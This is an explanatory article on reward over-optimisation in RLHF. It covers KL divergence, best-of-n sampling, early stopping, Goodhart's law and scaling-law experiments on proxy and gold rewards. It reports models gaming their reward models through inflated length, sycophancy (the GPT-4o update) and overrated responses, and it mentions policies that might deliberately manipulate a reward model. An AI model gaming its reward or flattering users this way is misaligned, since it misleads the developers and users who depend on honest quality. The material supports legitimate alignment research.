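# How the KL penalty, best-of-n sampling and early stopping limit reward over-optimisation

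## Reward models, over-optimisation and KL divergence

Reward over-optimisation occurs when developers train a language model, or filter its output, against an imperfect measure of quality. They want responses that people would judge to be good, but human judgement is slow and costly, so they optimise a cheaper score that approximates it. At first the responses improve along with the score, but past some point they get worse while the score keeps rising. The common remedies all limit how far the optimisation goes, which is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions.

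### The policy and the reward model

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over the possible responses to each prompt, called a *policy* in reinforcement learning. Training a policy shifts probability from some responses to others.

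Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of deciding which responses a language model should become more likely to give. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on human-written responses. The resulting model usually serves as the *reference model*, the starting point from which researchers measure later changes. Next, developers sample pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people which response in each pair is better, and train a *reward model* to predict their choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the policy, which is the language model being trained, so that responses with high reward-model scores become more probable.

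The second step uses comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the second answer wins. The reward model itself is often a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects those numbers to the choices:

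P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A. The formula gives A a 50% chance of being preferred when the two scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability the formula gives to the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every response's score doesn't change the probabilities, and a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

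Reward models of this kind can predict human preferences quite well. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on summaries of news articles, which the training data did not contain. The larger reward model agreed with human labellers 66.5% of the time, and the labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. The change of subject matter alone did that reward model little harm, but optimisation is a harder test.

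### Why a higher score can mean a worse response

The reward model's score is a *proxy reward*, the score that training or filtering optimises. An AI judge or a hand-written rule can also provide one. The *gold reward* is a measure of true quality that nobody optimises, ideally human judgement. Because careful measurement takes a great many human labels, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use a large reward model in place of human judgement, and much later work does the same. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

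Over-optimisation can occur because reinforcement learning moves the policy away from the responses used to train the reward model. Those responses came from the reference model, or something close to it, and the reward model's scores for them are reasonable. Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highest, which includes some good responses and some that are merely overrated. The further the policy moves, the fewer of its responses resemble the comparison data.

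More data of the same sort does not fully fix this, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Realistically, no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgement exactly. Training finds the setting with the smallest average error on the reference model's responses, so errors on responses that are rare there hardly count. Once the policy has moved, those responses may have become common, and a different setting would fit them better. Even unlimited comparisons would not remove the mismatch if they all came from the reference model. Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem that involves no language model. The "responses" are points in a plane, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. As the policy moved, the reward model ranked pairs of the policy's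 own outputs less and less accurately, and the true reward first improved and then worsened. Stiennon and colleagues had already found the same pattern in human judgements of summaries, where under heavy optimisation the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences.

Random error in the reward model does not necessarily make the gold reward decline. Gao and colleagues work through a case in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Picking responses with a high proxy score then selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. The gold reward still rises, but by less than the proxy. If the two variances are equal, it rises half as much on average. For the gold reward to decline, the noise must have a different distribution, or the relation between proxy and quality must weaken outside the training data.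 Gao and colleagues expect the second to be mainly responsible for the declines they measured.

The general principle is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that the law is a warning and not a theorem about every reward model. The law does not give the point at which a particular reward model will fail, so that point has to be measured.

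Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task, so a held-out set can be used to detect the problem. An over-optimised policy, as Lambert points out, really has become better at the proxy, and its scores hold up on held-out data too. Testing it on new prompts with the same reward model would therefore not detect the decline, which shows only under a different measure of quality.

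### Longer answers, not better ones

The most familiar symptom of over-optimisation is excessive length. Gao and colleagues sketch a case where the longer responses in the comparison data really are better, because they cover more. The reward model learns to score longer responses higher. The policy then produces longer and longer answers, and their scores keep rising long after the extra words stop helping.

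The bias toward longer responses is measurable in the reward model before any such training begins. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved a summary. When the edits also made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces the bias to the comparison data, in which longer responses win disproportionately often. The bias is hard to remove because the longer response is sometimes better. Two corrections that the paper reviews weakened the link between length and reward, but they lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response.

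Optimisation can greatly amplify this length bias. In an experiment from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning against a reward model increased the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. A variant of the same algorithm that corrects for length made comparable or larger gains in quality at 1,178 tokens, so the extra length had brought no benefit. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues used a reward based only on length and reproduced most of the apparent improvement that RLHF brings over supervised fine-tuning.

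Those cases show waste more than harm, but *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports damage to a model for legal reasoning. The proxy reward rose during training, and the finished model's answers were 86 words longer, with more citations and legal phrasing. However, its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points, as 141 answers changed from right to wrong and only 4 changed from wrong to right.

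Length is the easiest symptom of over-optimisation to count, but it is not the only one. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that agreed with almost anything users wrote, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert attributes this behaviour to a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the other rewards in training. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in trials preferred the new version. Some expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked flattery.

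### KL divergence

If a reward model is reliable only near the responses it learned from, it helps to have a number for how far the policy has moved away from them. For a prompt x, write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy produces response y, and π_ref(y|x) for the reference model's probability of the same response. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

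where the sum runs over every possible response y. In words: draw a response from the policy, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the policy is to produce it than the reference model, and average over many draws. That is also how one estimates it in practice, since nobody can list every response, while both models supply the probabilities for any response that comes up. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. A single draw can give a negative number. The true average never does.

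Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference model gives each of them half the time, and training moves the policy to 90/10. The first response is now 1.8 times as likely as before, and the second is 0.2 times as likely. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.588 and −1.609. Weighting them by the policy's own probabilities gives a KL divergence of 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609, or about 0.37 nats. At 100/0 the divergence would be ln 2, about 0.69 nats, which is the maximum for this prompt.

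KL divergence is asymmetric, so it is not strictly a distance. Swapping the two distributions in the example, so that the average runs over the 50/50 model, gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37. At 100/0, the divergence is 0.69 nats in one direction and infinite in the other. RLHF normally uses the direction in the formula above, with the policy's probabilities as the weights. In that direction, the divergence rises fairly little when the policy drops a response that the reference model often gives, but rises a lot when the policy takes up one that the reference model almost never gives. Moving a tenth of the probability onto a one-in-a-million response produces a divergence of about 1.06 nats, nearly three times that of the 90/10 shift. This asymmetry is rather well suited to limiting over-optimisation, because the reward model has had the least data on the reference model's rarest responses.

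The KL divergence of a response is also the sum of the average log-ratios at each token position, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. A policy that differs from the reference model by only 0.01 nats per token therefore differs by 3 nats over a 300-token answer. This means that KL per token and KL per response are not comparable, and that a policy's KL can rise just because its answers get longer.

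The KL is small when the policy assigns about the same probabilities to outputs as the reference model does, because every ratio is then close to 1 and every logarithm close to 0. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The formula does not include reward, so a change for the better and a change for the worse receive the same penalty if they shift the probabilities equally.

### Three brakes

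Over-optimisation can occur without reinforcement learning. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also finds it in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and in systems that only select among finished responses. Some limit is therefore needed wherever a system optimises against a proxy. The three common methods, the KL penalty, best-of-n sampling and early stopping, restrict how strongly a system can optimise against the reward model but do not correct the model's errors.

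A KL penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference model. The training objective subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the proxy reward, so moving further away improves the objective only if the proxy reward rises by more than the penalty. Best-of-n sampling leaves the reference model unchanged, draws n responses from it and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The number of samples limits the optimisation, and the KL divergence of the result grows only slowly with n. With early stopping, developers end the optimisation before the proxy reward reaches its maximum, or go back to a copy of the model saved before that point.

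## How true reward rises and then falls as the policy moves away

To find the turning point, researchers have to measure gold reward many times as a policy moves away from the reference model. Gao and colleagues could do this because their gold standard was a large reward model rather than human labellers.

### A reward model in place of the labellers

The stand-in was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project in RLHF. Gao and colleagues treated its scores, called gold scores, as the truth. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response with the higher gold score, and held back a tenth of the labels for validation. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. These proxies could capture the gold model only in part. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*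 (2023), which discusses the same design, explains that the proxies are smaller than the gold model because human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture.

They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. The PPO runs had no KL penalty. In separate runs, the penalty had widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Finally, they shifted all scores so that the reference model averaged zero, which means a positive gold reward is an improvement on that model.

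One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 samples, it was an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Gold scores on a single question vary erratically as n grows, but their average over many questions forms a smooth curve.

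### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plot gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves like a distance. If a policy divides its probability equally between two responses, moving it to 60/40 produces a KL divergence of 0.020 nats. Moving it twice as far, to 70/30, produces 0.082 nats, about four times as much, while d roughly doubles.

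Two simple formulas fit the measured gold reward R:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

The coefficients a and b are positive and depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a describes how fast the gold reward grows at first, and b describes how fast the gains erode. Since ln d grows more slowly than d, the gains erode more gradually under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n sampling.

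The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2b·d, is zero. This happens at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper's appendix gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) With the invented coefficients a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats. By d = 5, or 25 nats, it has fallen back to its starting value.

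For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·ln d, which reaches zero at the peak, where d = exp(a/b − 1). The bracket in the formula equals b there, so the peak's height is b·d. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, which are again invented values, the peak is at d = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and the gold reward is 1.79. The gain disappears only at about 148 nats.

A better reward model has a smaller b, which shifts the two peaks by very different amounts. In the best-of-n example, halving b doubles both the distance and the height of the peak. In the reinforcement learning example, lowering b by a quarter, to 0.3, moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raises it from 1.79 to 3.09. A rough estimate of the coefficients is therefore not enough to locate the peak of a reinforcement learning run.

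Both curves are fairly flat near the top. At half the peak's KL divergence, a policy already has 91% of the maximum gain under the best-of-n formula and 95% under the reinforcement learning formula, whatever the coefficients. At twice the peak's KL divergence, it retains 83% and 92%. Stopping somewhat early therefore loses little of the gain, and less than overshooting by the same factor.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas empirically, by trying several shapes. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the reference model, where its slope is infinite. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) removes that flaw, but the resulting curve extrapolated substantially worse. The best-of-n formula has stronger support. They chose it from results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it accurately predicted the gold scores when they later ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10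 nats. The proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to d, but they found no satisfactory formula for it.

### Noise in the proxy and unfamiliar responses

Gao and colleagues describe the two main causes of the gap between proxy and gold reward using terms from a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant. *Regressional Goodhart* is the effect of noise in the proxy. In the normally distributed case they consider, this noise slows the rise of the gold reward but cannot reverse it. *Extremal Goodhart* is the failure of the proxy on responses unlike its training data.

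The fitted curves suggest a way to separate the effects of noise and unfamiliar responses. If the proxy reward is a straight line in d, noise accounts for the difference between that line's slope and a. Unfamiliar responses account for most of the b term, which causes the gold reward's eventual decline. Suppose that the proxy reward rises by 1.4 per unit of d, another invented number, and that the gold reward follows the best-of-n example above. At the peak, d = 2.5, the proxy reward is 3.5 and the gold reward is 1.25, a gap of 2.25. Noise accounts for (1.4 − 1) × 2.5 = 1.0 of that gap, and the b term accounts for the other 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.25. At twice that distance, the noise part doubles to 2.0 and the b term quadruples to 5.0.

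This division is an interpretation that no experiment in the paper tests separately. If leaving the training data caused an error that grew in proportion to d, the method would count that error as noise. The same is true of causal Goodhart, the taxonomy's term for cases where the proxy rewards a feature that merely accompanies quality, such as length. The noise has to come from the proxy's own errors rather than from inconsistent labelling, because the gold model labelled every pair without randomness.

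### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger reward models raised the peak in true reward and delayed it. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n runs, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. In the reinforcement learning runs, they could keep the coefficient *a* fixed for all sizes and explain the differences with *b* alone, which fell as the reward model grew. Their interpretation of *b* implies that larger reward models are mainly better at judging unfamiliar responses.

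More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did barely better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Repeating the same data helped much less than collecting more. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, hardly better than the 0.686 from one pass, where guessing would give 0.693. A single pass over 8,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.655 and produced substantially better gold scores. Larger reward models did not need many fewer comparisons than small ones to cross the threshold, though this contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and the authors say it may be peculiar to their set-up.

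Earlier work found no clean formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes that the highest gold reward a proxy can deliver grows with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Its experiment uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, built on the Qwen3 family of open models. M ranges from 600 to 300,000, and best-of-n runs up to n = 8,192.

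The argument for the formula treats the quality of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about any others. The best of m draws lies about σ√(2 ln m) above the average, so the achievable gain grows no faster than the square root of ln M. A similar argument limits the gain at a given KL divergence to σ√(2·KL). The two limits stay equal if the KL divergence rises by the same amount as ln M, so by this argument ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation.

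For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic formulas fitted this proxy almost equally well. For the larger proxies, with noise-free labels, √(ln M) fitted better. Under either formula, the returns to increasing M diminish severely. The rule for the KL divergence is less secure, because the experiments did not train any policies and PPO uses much more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement.

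### Human judges, and training without a reward model

Stiennon and colleagues had measured a curve of this kind using human judgements two years before the synthetic experiment. They trained a series of summarisation policies with PPO against one reward model, each with a different penalty on KL divergence, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, up to a KL divergence of around 250 nats, the labellers' preference fell below the reward model's predictions. The curve has the same shape as the one Gao and colleagues found, although each of its points is a separate policy, whereas they followed single runs during training.

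Stiennon and colleagues also had people judge best-of-n samples up to n = 2,048. One of the scores used to pick the best sample was ROUGE, an automatic measure of the words a summary shares with a reference text. Quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level under ROUGE than under any of the learned reward models. A learned reward model can evidently be optimised further than a crude formula before quality falls, but not indefinitely.

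Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons. For each pair, it increases the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference model, by more than that of the rejected one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on Reddit summaries. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven settings of the coefficient that keeps the policy near the reference model. GPT-4 was the gold judge and compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

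Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the KL constraint was loose, the models often performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO was less prone to the decline, and its largest model showed little or none. The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fit the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about equally well, so these data support a rise and fall as d increases but don't favour the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula.

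The cause differs somewhat from that in ordinary RLHF. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two responses in each pair, so both can become less likely without increasing the loss. The lost probability has to go to responses that nobody compared. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible responses. The data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. Every policy that gives those two equal probability minimises the loss, including policies that put nearly all the probability on the third response, which does not appear in the data. In a slightly larger toy problem, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data.

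### AI judges and rubrics

More recent experiments find the same decline with newer forms of reward. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models to write stories, using other Qwen3 models as judges. Throughout training, the policy wrote new pairs of stories, a judge chose the better of each pair, and DPO updated the policy. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit users' votes on human-written stories.

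In eight matched pairs of runs, the policy's gold rating fell from its peak to the end of training by an average of 60 Elo points with verdict-only judges and 130 with reasoning judges. On the usual Elo scale, the peak version would beat the final one about 59% and 68% of the time, respectively. These averages somewhat overstate the decline, because the highest of nearly 50 noisy ratings will usually exceed the last one even if quality is constant. But some declines are too large for noise to explain. One policy fell from 803 to 501 and ended below a policy whose judge had received no special training.

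The judges' accuracy before policy training poorly predicted these outcomes. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold labels more often at every size, but verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak in seven of the eight comparisons. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. But the mismatch also appeared among reasoning judges alone. One judge was right 79.2% of the time after 250 steps of its own training and 82.3% after 300, yet the earlier version produced better policies.

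*Chasing the Tail* (2025) offers a possible explanation for such mismatches. It argues that a proxy's average error matters much less than its accuracy on the very best responses. As optimisation proceeds, more of the policy's responses come from this group, and a proxy that ranks ordinary pairs well can still fail to distinguish excellent responses from merely impressive ones.

True reward can also rise and then fall when the proxy is a rubric, a list of quality criteria that a judge checks one by one. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical rubrics reached its highest gold score, 31.2%, on a separate medical benchmark after about 240 steps. The proxy score kept rising to 72%, but after 360 more steps the policy was worse than at step 240. The decline was modest, averaging three points over the last 200 steps. In the science version of the experiment, the gold score fell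 22 points from its peak.

### Does a larger policy overshoot sooner?

Gao and colleagues saw no sign that a more capable policy finds a reward model's weaknesses faster when they compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. They repeated the comparison with a much larger reward model and saw similar results.

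In the DPO experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, by contrast, larger policies clearly did better. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference model under the same settings, and its performance began to decline almost immediately. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because DPO uses the policy itself as an implicit reward model. A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, and larger reward models withstand more optimisation.

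By contrast, Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked earlier when they trained policies of different sizes against a reasoning judge of fixed size. The policy with 8 billion parameters peaked at around step 130, the one with 4 billion at around step 320, and the two smallest near the end of the run. The largest policy still reached the highest peak. With a verdict-only judge, larger policies were better. These results are measured in training steps, and a large policy may move further in each step, so the peaks may still coincide at the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues reported that policy size made little difference, but they tested only two sizes. With a fixed reward model, a number of training steps that was safe for a small policy may be too many for a larger one.

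### Retraining the reward model

If the decline comes mostly from unfamiliar responses, an obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's current responses, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this *iterated RLHF* could gain. Suppose that k rounds divide a total distance d into equal steps of d/k, with a fresh reward model for each. One round then adds (d/k)(a − b·ln(d/k)) to the gold reward. Adding up all k rounds gives

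R(d) = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

which exceeds the result of a single round by b·d·ln k. In the earlier example, with b = 0.4 and d = 4.48, two rounds would raise the gold reward from 1.79 to 3.04, and four rounds to 4.28. The loss from noise remains, because retraining leaves a unchanged.

The calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that distances add up. It can't hold indefinitely, because it would imply that a hundred rounds, each continued to its own peak, gain a hundred times as much as one. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds, and also when the steps become too short.

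The closest available test is *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025). They ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million and proxies of 70 or 160 million, collecting preferences on 1,000 instructions in each round. After one round, policies that moved further than about 200 nats had negative gold scores, below their starting scores. After four rounds, this collapse no longer occurred in any variant that restarted the policy from the reference model. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, but some over-optimisation remained and the gains flattened after about three rounds.

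The flattening is compatible with ln k, which also grows more and more slowly, but the experiment does not really test the formula. Each round had the same number of training steps, so the rounds did not get shorter as their number increased. The best results came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, so the later reward models also had up to four times as much data. The most reliable approach returned the policy to the reference model at the start of every round, while the formula assumes that each round continues from the last.

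When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy, the results were much worse than when they started afresh. Once a policy had over-optimised, a better reward model could not correct it, and the average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to the policy's loss of variety, which leaves reinforcement learning with few alternatives to reward. Even with a retrained reward model, each round must therefore stop before the policy over-optimises, unless the next round starts afresh.

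### What a synthetic gold standard leaves out

A gold reward model learns from human comparisons of a limited range of responses, so its scores, like the proxy's, become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from its starting point. The two models may also make the same mistakes. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, both came from the GPT-3 family, and the proxy learned directly from the gold model's labels. An error they share raises both scores, so the gold scores don't show the decline in quality it causes. To the extent that this happens, human judges would see quality peak earlier or lower than the gold curve shows.

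In the riddle about the sponge, for example, the answer that the proxy scored highest among 30,000 samples describes a pothole as a "structural vulnerability" in a road surface. The gold model gave that answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48.

Human labels are also an imperfect standard, since labellers sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they want. Gao and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their work, because they measured only the gap between the proxy and the labels, not the gap between the labels and what people intend. They also doubt that their curves would hold for a policy that could deliberately manipulate its reward model, which theirs could not. Nearly all their results come from one set of prompts, with mostly default settings for PPO.

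The story-writing experiments show how much can depend on the choice of gold judge. Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the peaks of their runs. It chose the story from the policy trained with a verdict-only judge in 42 pairs, too close to half to confirm the original gold judge's ranking. In one of their runs, 94% of the stories from the checkpoint with the highest gold rating had the same opening line.

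## How the KL penalty holds a policy near its starting point

Under a KL penalty, a policy trained to the end settles somewhere short of the proxy's maximum. A short derivation shows exactly where.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

For a prompt x, the objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the proxy reward, E is the average over responses y drawn from the policy, and the *penalty coefficient* β is a positive number that sets how much each nat of divergence lowers the objective. At β = 0.5, one more nat of divergence lowers the objective unless it raises the average proxy reward by at least half a point.

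With no KL penalty (β = 0), the best policy would give the highest-scoring response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a perfect reward, because the unpenalised objective does not reward variety. They cite studies of translation, summarisation and dialogue in which maximising a reward made the text less fluent and less varied.

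To find the optimum for a positive β, note that both terms of J are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one sum:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the values in the denominator do not add up to one. Let Z be their total over all responses. Dividing by Z turns them into a probability distribution,

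π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is largest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only if π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. It is the *exponential tilt* of the reference model, which multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

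He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a paper on image generators, compare the probabilities of two outputs under the tilt:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

A one-point lead in proxy reward multiplies one response's odds over another by 2.7 at β = 1, by 7.4 at β = 0.5 and by 28 at β = 0.3. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change these odds, but doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A value of β therefore means little unless the scale of the reward model is known. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fixed that scale in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* by normalising their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's responses.

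### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a dull one, a good one, and a rare bad one that the proxy overrates. The reference model produces them with probabilities 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −2. The proxy reward therefore equals the gold reward for 99.9% of the reference model's responses.

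At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 20.1, which gives 0.7, 0.813 and 0.020. Dividing each by their sum, 1.533, gives the probabilities in the third row below.

| β | Dull | Good | Overrated | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 58.5% | 41.2% | 0.4% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
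| 1 | 45.7% | 53.0% | 1.3% | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 34.6% | 61.8% | 3.6% | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 21.1% | 66.7% | 12.2% | 1.03 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 2.3% | 26.9% | 70.8% | 2.39 | −1.15 | 4.5 |

Gold reward peaks at about 0.55, near β = 0.7. With β = 1, the policy stops short of that peak, although moving further would still raise its proxy reward. Its gold reward is only about 0.04 below the peak. With β = 0.5, the policy moves past the peak and its gold reward ends 0.12 below it. With β = 0.3, gold reward ends far below its starting value, while proxy reward is the highest in the table.

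The collapse is abrupt because the factor is exponential. The overrated response starts out 299 times less likely than the good one but scores two points more, so it becomes more likely once exp(2/β) exceeds 299, which happens when β falls below 0.35. If the overrated response had started with a probability of one in a million, β could have fallen to 0.16 before it overtook the good one.

Choosing β = 0.7 required the gold rewards, which developers don't have. If the bad response had a gold reward of −20 instead of −2, the best β would be about 1.7. If the proxy were right and the response's gold reward were 3, any penalty would reduce quality. The probabilities, proxy rewards and KL divergences would be the same in all three cases, so developers couldn't tell them apart using what they normally monitor in training. The bad response would appear about twice, on average, in a thousand comparisons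 of two responses each. Developers can only try several values of β and have people rate the results, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports poor ratings at both β = 0 and β = 2, and the best ratings at around 0.01 to 0.02.

Because the penalty does not depend on quality, it also holds back the good response, although the proxy is wrong only about the bad one. He et al. therefore penalise only the images with suspicious scores, about a tenth of each batch. They treat a score as suspicious if the image ranks much higher within its batch under the proxy than under two other reward models. They report that this is enough to prevent reward hacking, but it depends on the other reward models not sharing the proxy's mistake.

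### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilt as Bayesian inference, a way of revising beliefs using evidence. The reference model is the *prior*, the distribution before any evidence. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the tilt is the *posterior*, the revised distribution.

Their appendix treats the reward as the logarithm of a probability, for example the probability that a text is inoffensive. The posterior is then the distribution of the reference model's texts, given that they are inoffensive. The three-response example fits this scheme after subtracting 3 from every score, which leaves the tilt unchanged. At β = 1 the three factors become 0.05, 0.14 and 1. If we draw responses from the reference model and accept each with probability equal to its factor, about 7.6% get through, and they follow exactly the distribution in the table. At β = 0.3 only 0.14%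 would get through, so filtering needs many samples to produce a strong tilt. Reinforcement learning instead trains the policy towards the same distribution, since maximising J is equivalent to minimising KL(π ‖ π*), which statisticians call variational inference.

In this interpretation, β determines how much weight the evidence gets. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that using a weak penalty is like taking the observation as almost certainly true, while using a strong one is like making a modest update on it.

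The Bayesian view explains why a penalised policy keeps much of the reference model's variety. It also distinguishes choosing the wrong target from failing to reach it. Over-optimisation comes from choosing the wrong target. At β = 0.3, the policy in the example matches its posterior perfectly, but its gold reward is −1.15 because the evidence was wrong.

Ziegler and colleagues measured a failure of the second kind. They used a known reward, the output of a sentiment classifier, and estimated the tilt by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After training on 2 million continuations, their policy earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence. More training closed most of the gap. They could not make the estimate at larger divergences because it would have needed too many samples, since very few of the reference model's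 continuations have significant weight.

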